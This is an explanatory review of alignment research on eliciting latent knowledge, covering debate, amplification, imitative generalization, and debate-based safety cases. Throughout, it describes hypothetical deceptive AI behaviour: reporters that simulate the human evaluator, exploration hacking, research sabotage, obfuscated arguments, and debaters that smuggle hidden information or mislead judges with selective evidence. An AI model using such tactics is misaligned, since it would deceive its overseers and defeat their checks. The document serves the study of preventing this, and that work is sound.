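This matters when the right subquestions are hard to find. Suppose the question is which of a million holiday destinations is best, and a person can reliably compare any two. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if one exists, so two statements are enough. An amplified person who compares destinations in pairs needs a tree about 20 levels deep. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage disappears if the developer also trains the model that asks subquestions to compete against the one that answers them.

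Debate therefore partly answers the objection that people can't always see how to divide a hard problem. The debaters can find the division, if one exists and the judge can follow the piece in dispute. But debate is riskier than imitation, because debaters learn by trial and error to influence a judge, and the main protection against manipulation is an opponent that can expose it.

### The 2025 safety case

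Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Theirs concerns an AI that carries out research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument makes four claims:

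1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training while the AI is in use keeps the error rate below a chosen limit.
4. An AI with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that would explore every argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge on each path. The developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and reasons to think the process usually finds the truth. Even the imaginary process could fail if a debater changes the sense of a term between parts of an argument. Cross-examination guards against this, but the version of debate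 in the sketch doesn't include it.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. A version of the AI trained to check papers then debates this output several times, and the developer uses it only if it passes every time. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad. If sabotage needs 50 bad actions, the ten in one run aren't enough. But five coordinated runs could supply all 50, so the developer resets the data centre after each run.

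Debate can't guarantee all of this by itself. An AI might avoid a winning strategy during training so that training never reinforces it, for instance by withholding a counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. They expect to need new methods for examining a model's internals. The developer must also secure the data centre and show that human judges don't make systematic errors.

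The error limit offers little protection where one mistake can be disastrous. In the SmartVault, a reporter that answers correctly 99% of the time can still miss the theft of the diamond. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their argument to high-stakes settings, but conclude that current techniques can't make it strong even for low-stakes ones.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have often used one to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to many other alignment safety cases, because the sketch specifies how to train the AI, including continued training during use.

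A more basic difficulty for ELK is that a model's knowledge may consist of rules of thumb learned from many examples. Buhl and colleagues warn that turning such knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require very large trees, and that some truths may be impossible to argue for in this way. If the SmartVault's predictor holds its knowledge in this form, Bob might be able to tell from its internal activity that the diamond is gone but have no argument the judge could follow.

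## The objection that training finds knowledge more cheaply than science can explain it

People might be able to understand everything a predictor has learned, but only by using more resources than any developer would spend. ARC bases its main objection to IDA and debate on this possibility, and the ELK report sums up the objection as "gradient descent is more efficient than science". *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* points out that this is the only counterexample the report gives to either method.

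### How the argument runs

Christiano and colleagues grant that IDA and debate produce honest assistants, whose help lets people label attacks they would otherwise miss. Real assistants might fall short in many ways, and Christiano had studied how. But he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if the assistants were honest.

The assistants help people with what the report calls "doing science", which covers all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, such as reading, weighing arguments and running experiments.

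The objection has five steps:

1. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. Gradient descent makes a long series of small adjustments that reduce the network's errors, and nobody has to understand any of them.
2. People improve their understanding through changes they can follow. There is no general reason why this should lead to the same knowledge for the same amount of computation. Science may be cheaper for some kinds of knowledge and gradient descent for others.
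3. A competitive method can use only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark. When the developer reaches that limit, the predictor may still know things that people and their assistants don't.
4. A bad reporter can work out what someone with the best affordable understanding would conclude, and give that answer. It matches every label, because people with that understanding supplied the labels.
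5. The vault's AI later finds a plan that fakes the camera's picture through an effect nobody has explained. The reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

### The condition on cost

The argument depends on a comparison between two amounts of computation. Let B be the computation needed to train the unaligned benchmark, and let a be the overhead a developer will accept, as a fraction of B. Let K be everything the predictor knows that a person would need in order to recognise a faked picture. Finally, let E(K) be the extra computation needed for people to understand K, including the cost of training their assistants. The objection applies if

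E(K) > aB.

This condition is easier to meet than ARC's slogan suggests. If the developer accepts an overhead of 10%, the objection applies even when explaining K takes only a fifth as much computation as training. ARC ideally wants the overhead to shrink as a fraction of B, which requires E(K) to grow more slowly than B. However, according to the report, a developer would probably train the assistants and the predictor together, and any computation they share would lower E(K).

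To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose the benchmark requires 1,000,000 units of resources and the developer accepts an overhead of 100,000. The predictor has learned 1,000 physical effects that could change the camera's picture, and some are much harder to explain than others.

| Effects the predictor has learned | Cost of explaining each | Total cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
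| 900 simple ones | 50 | 45,000 | Yes |
| 90 harder ones | 500 | 45,000 | Yes |
| 10 very obscure ones | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | No |

Explaining all 1,000 effects would take 1,090,000 units, almost eleven times the permitted overhead. The developer uses 90,000 units to explain the first 990, and the remaining 10,000 units aren't enough to explain even one of the other ten. People now understand those 990 effects, use them to attack the vault in every way they can think of, and label the results correctly. The direct translator and a reporter that accounts for only the 990 effects both get a perfect score.

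The 99% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the vault's AI searches for plans whose forecasts look good rather than picking plans at random. If protecting the diamond is difficult and one of the ten obscure effects can freeze the camera's picture, the AI may well choose a plan that uses that effect.

The human operator might accidentally cause the same effect during training without noticing that anything had happened to the camera. The wrong label, "yes", would then count against the direct translator.

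### Proteins and the strength of the claim

Christiano and colleagues argue that the gap in cost is plausible using the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. They compare an imagined, more powerful successor to AlphaFold with an imagined model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. They also imagine a future in which the best way to study biology is to train large networks to predict how living systems behave. People might then know nothing about these networks except that they predict well.

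This is an appeal to intuition, since neither model exists and nobody has measured the resources they would need. The report acknowledges this in a footnote, which calls the gap plausible, at least on the surface. It adds that the objection would fail if there were a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. To satisfy the inequality, the argument would also have to show that they could do so within the budget.

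ARC didn't see how anyone would make that argument. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact by some method, the breaker can say no. The objection therefore stands until someone refutes it, which is an easy standard to meet. It would take experiments to find out how often trained networks actually contain knowledge that takes too much work to explain.

### Inaccessible information

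Christiano had described an earlier version of the problem in 2020, which he called "inaccessible information". Information is inaccessible unless someone can check it directly, or the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly also reports it correctly. For example, a developer can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts. Similarly, people can check what their bank statement shows more easily than how much money they really have.

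*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the challenge with a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network on this data. The network then accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. These people can make good forecasts without having discovered the laws of motion, and they wouldn't learn those laws from further accurate forecasts.

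Christiano worried less about scientific theories, which are usually simple, than about knowledge that resembles intuition. For example, an experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but be able to say little about why, except that such feelings have usually been right.

Christiano's account also included a forerunner of the human simulator. This model answers a question by working out which answer will make the person training it happiest. He argued that by the time a model is about as capable as a person, this strategy should score at least as well as honesty.

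He concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be a complete solution, because amplification would eventually fail to produce some of the knowledge that a trained model had. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up.

### Why ARC cares about the cost

The vault's owner could do without knowledge that nobody can explain, but Christiano argued in 2020 that this would put people at a serious disadvantage. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on figures that are easy to measure. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure, until its code was impossible to maintain, its customers lost patience and its research stopped. People who relied only on facts they could check might lose out in the same way to AI systems that used all their knowledge.

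Christiano also thought the competition would be uneven. To use AI safely for its own long-term good, humanity needs to know specifically whether a plan would leave people better off. A dangerous AI needs only some long-term goal whose success it can predict, and almost any such goal would give it a reason to gain influence.

Other developers may have strong incentives to use such knowledge anyway, so ARC wants a method that removes the economic reason for taking this risk. It wants this to hold even in the pessimistic case where AI quickly develops knowledge that is broad, extremely useful and impossible for people to follow. An owner who pays ten times as much to protect one diamond solves the problem for that diamond but gives other developers no reason to do the same.

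### Searching for better beliefs directly

If gradient descent finds knowledge so easily, people could try using it to improve their own understanding. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed about a month after his account of inaccessible information. It made him more optimistic about IDA and debate because it seemed to offer a way to avoid what he saw as one of their largest remaining obstacles.

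The method searches for a set of beliefs, Z, that would help people make better predictions. Z might be a few pages of background material or the equivalent of a whole library. People judge how plausible Z is before they look at the data. They also take Z as true and predict the outcomes of individual cases, and a model learns to imitate their predictions. The search then looks for the Z that maximises

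log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Here P(Z) is the plausibility that people give to Z, x is a situation, and y is what happened in it. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that people who accept Z would give to that outcome. The sum runs over all recorded cases, so a surprising belief can score highest if it leads to much better predictions.

In another invented example, Z is the claim that reading one memory location repeatedly can corrupt the camera's picture. People give Z a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. Those who accept it give a probability of 90% to what the camera showed after each burst of reading, while those who reject it give 50%. After five cases, accepting Z scores −7.4 and rejecting it scores −3.5, so rejection wins with the higher score. Acceptance takes the lead at the twelfth case, and after 20 cases it scores −9.0, compared with −13.9 for rejection.

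In this process, a computer searches for claims, and people only judge how plausible each claim is and what it implies for one case at a time. They don't have to discover the claim or derive it from physics. The developer can therefore hope to find the best beliefs that gradient descent can reach within the budget, rather than the best that science can reach. People who adopt those beliefs can operate the vault and label attacks that science would have missed. A reporter that simulates someone who has only the scientific understanding gets these labels wrong.

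Imitative generalization doesn't replace IDA or debate. If Z is the size of a library, nobody can read all of it, so people need assistants or debaters to find the parts that matter for a given case. One variant is itself an unusual form of debate in which debaters propose whole models of the world and people compare these models with the training data.

The search may also take a lot of computation. To be competitive, it must be nearly as easy as ordinary training, but a text that captures everything a network knows could be far longer than the network. Christiano suggested that a second model could store Z compactly and write out passages as needed. The ELK report calls the approach even more speculative than IDA and debate. As before, Christiano and colleagues assume that it works and ask what could still go wrong.

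### When the best model has no place for the diamond

The remaining problem is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of basic concepts a person or an AI uses to describe the world. ARC hopes that the search will add to people's existing concepts, for example by explaining transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the search selects beliefs mainly for how well they predict what the camera shows. The beliefs that do this best may not include diamonds or robbers, or they may keep the familiar words but change their meanings, which could be worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such beliefs could predict the camera's picture very well but be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

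The standard example of a mismatch is an AI that describes the world as atoms while people describe it as solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find the example useful but think such a mismatch is unlikely. They add that if it did occur, science might work unusually well, because people could track how the atoms make up the objects. An AI could also work at a higher level than people do. For example, it might forecast social change using principles about how ideas spread, and those principles might never refer to what any individual wants or believes.

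They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe in either way. In the large language models of 2021, they saw some internal computations they recognised and many they didn't. They thought these models might use mostly human concepts that researchers had yet to identify. They also thought some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation, and that such thinking might become more common as models improved.

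An unfamiliar model may still be useful, since people can study how it works. Christiano and colleagues compare this with receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Working out the code from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. Given the code, people could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to tables, diamonds and people. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it, and the whole task might take only a few years.

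ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive, rather than just the hope that they would, because a developer could turn that description into a way of training the reporter. Without one, the developer still has the original problem of a network that predicts well and no way to be sure that a reporter is translating its knowledge. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how training could then produce a human simulator, because the simplest way to get from the AI's concepts to human ones may be to generate a video from the AI's model and work out, in human terms, what could have produced it.

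A developer might try to prevent the mismatch by rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people understand. The original objection about cost applies here too. If the best predictions depend on unfamiliar concepts, a developer who doesn't impose this restriction will have a better system.

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the search for the right correspondence. In 2021 ARC was very unsure how much of ELK this covered, and suggested it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

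### Why better labels need a penalty as well

IDA, debate and imitative generalization all improve the labels. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels would not be enough, and that a developer must also use a regularizer, a penalty that favours the honest reporter.

A later result supports the conclusion that labels alone can't guarantee honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. They consider an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. They prove that if the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

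In their example, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that a human engineer has labeled without error. It may still learn to say what the engineer would say, and so miss flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The result is stronger if the engineer makes errors in training that the AI can learn to predict, because every fully capable system will then simulate the engineer.

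The theorem about perfect labels shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the danger exists even without ontology mismatch. Their result wouldn't apply to an evaluator that never made a mistake in any situation. An amplified overseer that knew everything the predictor knew would come close to this, but ARC's argument about the resources required is a reason to doubt that a developer could build one.

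A regularizer can require much less computation, because it changes how the developer trains the reporter but not the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor, a penalty that doubles the reporter's share raises the overhead to only 20% of the predictor's training computation. But it is hard to find a penalty that reliably favours honesty. Besides penalties on complexity and computation, Christiano and colleagues considered three others and found a counterexample to each.

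One proposal penalises a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor first computes that a robber takes the diamond, then what the camera will show. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the theft is clear, while a human simulator seems to need the final picture. The penalty can fail if the robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and decides later whether to steal it. The simulator can then predict straight away that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, so it can report that the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether there will be a theft.

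Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator works with only one predictor and gives nonsense with any other. The human simulator needs only the video and the planned actions, so it works with almost any predictor. However, it could avoid the penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense with all others. This takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as it might be if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

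The last penalises inconsistent answers. Two attacks might be nearly identical, except that a person can see the tampering in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably a human simulator. A more sophisticated simulator could produce answers that would look consistent to a person, but without information about which other cases the developer planned to compare, it might have to consider an enormous number of possibilities. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a simulator could still pass the checks, but thought their argument for this was far from conclusive. They left open the possibility that some set of checks would make honesty the easiest strategy.

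They also regard the search for a regularizer as closely related to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In both, researchers need a rule for deciding which of several readings of a network is right. The Alignment Research Center considers its search for mechanistic explanations of networks the most promising approach to the agenda set out in the ELK report. One of its current goals is to understand a network's outputs better than is possible by running the network on random inputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the next step as using such explanations to detect and address misalignment.

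## Whether paying for more computing would answer the objection

If IDA and debate fail only because they need too much computation, a developer could pay for it. Some people think a high price is no reason to reject a method that works. ARC doubts that any amount of computation would be enough.

### The case for paying

Murphy, an AI safety researcher, defended the more expensive option in August 2022 in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*. Murphy had expected the ELK report to show that both methods were fatally flawed, and became more optimistic about them after finding that its only objection was their cost.

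In ARC's story, the reporter misses the tampering because the developer stopped putting computation into human understanding too early. Murphy calls this a design mistake and says a good design would require enough computation for a robust reporter. In the earlier example of 1,000 physical effects, the benchmark used 1,000,000 units and explaining every effect took another 1,090,000. An owner willing to use a little over twice the benchmark's computation in total could therefore have had every effect explained.

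Murphy also suggests training the vault's AI itself by debate. But the debaters would still have to forecast what each plan would do. If they learned to forecast by gradient descent, they could have the same kind of unexplained knowledge as the predictor, and a plan could win because neither debater could explain what was wrong with it. If they used only forecasts they could explain, the vault would have to do without plans that depend on forecasts they couldn't explain.

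Murphy's last point is that the vault's owner isn't competing with anyone. In a comic scene at a yacht party, the owner admits that the diamond is gone and that the vault's arm was holding a photograph in front of the camera. The owner's friends recall that a vault based on debate was available for five times the price. It wouldn't have mattered if somebody else had found a cheaper way to protect a different diamond. A vault that loses its diamond isn't competitive in any useful sense, since leaving the diamond unguarded would be even cheaper.

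This is a good argument about a single vault, but Murphy accepts that cost could be crucial in a race between AI developers, and guesses that ARC had such a race in mind. Christiano and colleagues worry that someone else will build the cheaper, riskier system, and one careful owner can't prevent that.

In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* (Christiano, 2022), which announced a contest for solutions, one participant gave a more moderate answer. The participant was considering a proposal to make a predictor use only concepts that people understand, which could leave a developer behind competitors who didn't. The participant thought this could still work in practice if the disadvantage were small and developers agreed not to build the riskier kind of system, but noted that ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that form. Whether developers could withstand the disadvantage, or would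 agree to accept it, is a separate question from whether the method elicits the truth.

### Knowing when to stop

An owner willing to pay also has to know how much is enough. Suppose people explain the 1,000 effects in order of difficulty and label the training cases using what they have learned so far. Suppose also that the reporter simulates a person with exactly that understanding.

| Units spent on explanations | Effects explained | Reporter's errors on labelled cases | Effects left |
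|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 90,000 | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| 190,000 | 991 | 0 | 9 |
| 590,000 | 995 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,090,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The owner can see the first three columns but not the last. The reporter's score is perfect throughout, so it gives no reason to keep spending. The rate of discovery can mislead too, because nothing new turns up between 90,000 and 190,000 units. An owner who stopped after 50,000 units without a discovery would leave ten effects unfound.

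The owner could compare the predictor's forecasts with those of people and their assistants. If the predictor is more accurate, it has probably learned something they haven't. But an effect that appears in one recorded case in a million hardly changes average accuracy, and the vault's AI could still choose a plan that uses that effect.

Another participant in the contest discussion proposed training the reporter with a series of increasingly capable evaluators. The first would be easy to fool, and the hundredth would have human ability. Whenever the reporter learned to simulate the current evaluator, the developer would punish it severely and move on to a slightly stronger one. This was meant to teach the reporter never to deceive anyone. But the method relies on a stronger evaluator to expose a simulation of a weaker one, so it can't expose a simulation of the strongest evaluator.

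Checking the assistants' work can also take a lot of computing. A sound way of splitting up a question can look the same as one that includes a subquestion the assistants can't answer, and the overseer may have to expand the whole tree to tell them apart. For the six-level tree described earlier, that means 1,111,111 calls instead of eleven.

Somebody also asked whether people are confident that they know all the latent knowledge of any existing model, even a small one. Developers could use such a model to test a rule for when to stop, because they could count what the rule had missed. They would still have to assume that the rule worked on much larger models.

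### ELK without a limit on cost

One participant in the same discussion asked for a strategy that ARC believed would solve ELK if it were not too expensive. ARC replied that the methods based on doing science "do feel like they work if you have enough compute". This was one reason the report emphasised cost, since ARC would otherwise have had to explain its doubts with increasingly strange counterexamples.

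Another participant asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if cost didn't matter. ARC was more doubtful here, and guessed that having AI help people improve their understanding would still fail, at least without a lot more work. It gave three reasons.

However much the developer spends, people can label only some of the situations that might arise, and ARC has no scheme for choosing which ones to label. Even after people have explained all 1,000 effects, there are 499,500 ways to combine two of them and about 166 million ways to combine three. A reporter could be right about every combination in the training data and still be wrong about others.

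This can lead to an inner alignment problem, in which a model does what its developer wants during training but has learned an aim that leads it to do something else later. Researchers sometimes set such problems aside by assuming that the stakes are low, meaning that a few mistakes can't do serious harm and the developer has time to retrain the model. ARC says that this assumption doesn't avoid the problem here. One likely reason is that developers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they wouldn't notice tampering that the reporter hides.

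ARC thinks it is unclear whether HCH, in which a person can consult endless copies of themselves, would work out all of science, even with unlimited time. A proof that it would might come close to solving ELK. Without one, asking AI systems to help people understand the world partly leaves those people and systems to find the solution. ARC added that anyone relying on a scaled-up version of human deliberation would probably have to solve the whole alignment problem along the way, which makes ELK less useful as a separate problem when the budget is unlimited.

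ARC thinks that even if HCH worked well, "internal consequentialists" would probably take it over. These are processes inside the system that choose actions based on the results they expect. For example, a team looking for a good plan might find that a search program gives excellent answers and rely on it more and more. If the program has its own aim and works out consequences faster than the team, it could give answers that serve that aim, and the team might not notice.

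ARC didn't know how to deal with this without some form of competitiveness, although a weaker form might be enough. This undermines Murphy's point that the owner has no rivals. Even if nobody else is building a vault, the part of the system that people understand may have to keep up with the parts they don't.

ARC called its counterexamples "a bit of a mess" and said it wanted clearer ones. The existing counterexamples are much less precise than the objection about cost, which specifies what the bad reporter does and why it passes training. They are a reason to doubt that unlimited computation would solve ELK, but don't show that it wouldn't.

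### Why a slow solution may be no easier to find

The participant who asked for a strategy that failed only on cost did so because it is often easier to find an inefficient solution and improve it than to find an efficient one from the start.

ARC had no such strategy for systems far more capable than people. It didn't know how to solve the problem even with an enormous amount of computing, and thought that anyone who did would probably be most of the way to a full solution. It guessed that a method guaranteed to take at most 2ⁿ times as long as the benchmark would be about as hard to find as one guaranteed to take at most ten times as long. Here n presumably measures the size of the problem, and 2ⁿ is more than a billion when n is 30.

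It is hard to be certain that any fixed amount of computation would be enough. If the builder claims that people can learn whatever the predictor knows with ten times the computation, the breaker can describe a fact that takes a hundred times as much. If the builder raises the limit to a billion times, the breaker can choose a harder fact, or one that people would never discover. Allowing more computation isn't enough for the builder to win, because the builder still needs a reason why human understanding must eventually catch up with the predictor's.

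An exhaustive search could produce a correct answer, but people would still have to recognise it. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a computer could list every text of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. One of them might correctly describe how repeated memory reads corrupt the camera's picture, but it would be mixed in with false and meaningless ones. If people had a reliable way to recognise it, a developer might be able to train a model to find it much faster. This fits another of ARC's reasons for concentrating on fast solutions, which was that all the plausible approaches it knew of seemed likely to be roughly competitive.

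ARC also found it hard to distinguish a high cost from a limit on ability. It thought methods such as IDA and debate might scale arbitrarily far, at least to the equivalent of NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. NEXP contains all of PSPACE. In practice, the main limit is how capable the assistants or debaters are. When they fail to answer a question, the owner may not know whether they need ten times as much computation or would never find the answer.

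### Predicting people instead of the world

Developers willing to give up some of the model's ability have the simpler option, suggested by ARC, of training it to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen.

In the SmartVault, people and their assistants would study a plan and estimate the chance that the diamond would stay safe. The model would learn to give the same estimates, and the vault would choose plans with high ones. Training wouldn't directly reward the model for discovering effects that people knew nothing about, so it would put less pressure on the model to acquire knowledge that they couldn't reach. The developer could still use science and debate to improve people's estimates, and the model's estimates would improve with them.

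The drawback is that the model would be limited to what people understand. A model trained to predict biologists' guesses about how a protein folds would repeat their mistakes, whereas AlphaFold is useful because it learned from the actual shapes of proteins. If a thief froze the camera's picture through an effect that nobody had explained, the model wouldn't predict the attack, but an ordinary predictor might, which would let the vault prevent it.

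This option doesn't make the search for plans completely safe either. If people wrongly believed that some sequence of actions was harmless, the vault could choose it and lose the diamond. The search might also find a plan that exploited a mistake in their reasoning to tamper with the camera. But the search would no longer favor plans that produced a convincing fake picture, because the fake wouldn't itself raise a plan's score.

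A developer could also pay for a system that is easier to read. One participant suggested making certain layers of a neural network communicate only in ordinary language. People would check that the messages were meaningful and concise, and less capable AIs would paraphrase them between layers to disrupt any hidden code. The participant expected this to make the system much less efficient or capable, although the loss would perhaps be smaller for extremely advanced systems.

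ARC replied that the safety of this design depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer trains each part to carry out a good process that people understand, ARC thinks the system is safe but has roughly the same limits as amplification and debate. It may still be good enough if developers show a lot of restraint. If the developer instead adjusts the messages until the system gets good results, the words may not work as they appear to. ARC considers this dangerous by default, even when every message is in plain English. ARC would rather carefully add small opaque parts to a process people understand than add controls such as paraphrasing to an opaque system.

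### Correct verdicts and selective evidence

Even if a developer spent enough to make every debate end in the right verdict, the debaters could still choose which true evidence the judge saw. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and there are several ways to prove it. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can choose evidence that suggests that cause. The verdict is correct, but the judge may also form an opinion about why the bridge is unsafe, which nobody debated.

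Holland and colleagues study the general problem mathematically, using debates about a computation with random steps. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit will be 1, and Bob can challenge her if he thinks she is wrong. The judge then tests the disputed probability by sampling.

Alice also knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. If it is "yes", she raises each probability by a small amount, Δ, and if it is "no", she lowers each one by Δ. Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors because they work from samples. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice's chance of winning hardly changes if Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger when small errors in individual steps have more effect on the final result. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the information the judge receives about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up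 to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps.

In the least sensitive case covered by these results, d is 150, so Alice can shift each probability by up to 1/2,400. If she shifts them by 1/2,500, Δ²T reaches 1 after 6.25 million steps. By then, the record can contain a substantial part of the hidden answer, although the theorem doesn't give the amount.

These theorems show that a correct verdict can come with hidden information, but not that the judge notices the information or believes anything false as a result. Holland and colleagues mention distorted beliefs as another aim a debater might have but prove nothing about it. The claim that selective evidence could mislead a judge therefore rests on examples like the bridge.

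Even a misleading debate of this kind could satisfy ELK, which requires only a truthful answer to the question. But the vault's owner also has to decide what to do next. Bob could correctly show that the diamond will disappear while choosing evidence that makes the owner suspect the guards instead of the vault's AI.

Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which also lets Bob challenge Alice if her probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. This can detect a steady shift of about 1/(d√W), so checking 10,000 steps together reveals shifts a hundred times smaller than 1/d. When Alice's claim is true, she wins at least 60% of the time if she doesn't shift her probabilities, and less than 1% of the time if her shift is large enough to detect. But the judge has to check more steps as W grows, and the test detects only a steady drift. Alice could raise some probabilities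 and lower others in a prearranged pattern, so that the changes cancelled out in the average.

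## How much computing an honest debater needs

Debate requires time from the judge and computation from the debaters. Computer scientists have proved that the judge can need only a short time even for very hard questions. The debaters' computation is harder to limit, because an honest debater may have to search an enormous argument for one false step.

### The judge's time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by Debate Query Complexity, the fewest bits the judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict. With cross-examination, this number is at most log₂(s) + 3 for a circuit of s logic gates.

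The same trick works for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. Where the judge would normally have to study a long transcript to work out who won, Alice can instead write out every step of the judge's calculation, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. If the question has n bits and the calculation takes n³ steps, the judge reads at most 3 log₂(n) + 3 bits, or about 63 for a question of a million bits. In general, the judge needs only O(log n) bits, a number that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log n.

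This can't be improved much. Across all possible inputs, a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n), or about 20 for a million bits. Choosing bits at random and accepting a wrong verdict one time in three would save at most about three bits.

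These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, as real AI systems do.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano described a dishonest strategy that exploits this limited power in *Debate update* (2020). In tests with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

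Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range below its square root, where the smaller factor would lie, into 1,000 intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

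Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false. To know which, Bob would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers of this size. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right interval. Alice then divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and he has to guess again. He would need about 103 correct guesses in a row to reach the factor.

Bob can offer his own proof that the quick test is reliable, but Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake she can't find. The judge then hears the same complaint from both sides. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

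Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring, so if it contained a mistake, Alice should be able to find it. They worried more about ordinary questions, for which they gave a general recipe. Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support a false answer. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

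The judge can't reject arguments just for being long and fragile, because honest arguments can be both. An expert may reach an answer quickly by intuition but need hundreds of steps to justify it to someone without that intuition, and a mistake in any step could invalidate the whole argument.

If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 at random finds the mistake only 1% of the time. A developer who has enough computation to check all 10,000 doesn't need a debate, since each debater can write out a full argument and a model trained to imitate human judges can check every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might work for arguments too large for a person to check unaided, but that the arguments might still have to be small relative to the computation used in training. They thought the same limit might apply to IDA.

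### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can check each step by predicting what a person would say about it, so he can find any false step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs about T log T steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

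The paper gives the example of training an AI to draft legal contracts, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Debate lets a lawyer grade each training example by reading a small, fixed number of passages instead of the whole contract. The method also works when people's judgements vary. Alice then states how likely a person is to approve each step, and the judge samples opinions on the step that Bob disputes.

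Under this proposal, the debate continues after training, but without human judges. The developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Running the system therefore takes more computing than in the original proposal, where the finished system could give its answer without a debate.

The main difficulty is the size of T. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to that paper, considers an AI that has learned shortcuts from its training data. It may solve a problem in far fewer steps than any argument people can judge would take, and the full argument could be as long as the training data. Suppose the AI needs a million steps, and explaining each one takes a million steps that people can follow. The full argument then has a trillion steps, so an honest debater does at least a million times as much work as the AI did to find the answer.

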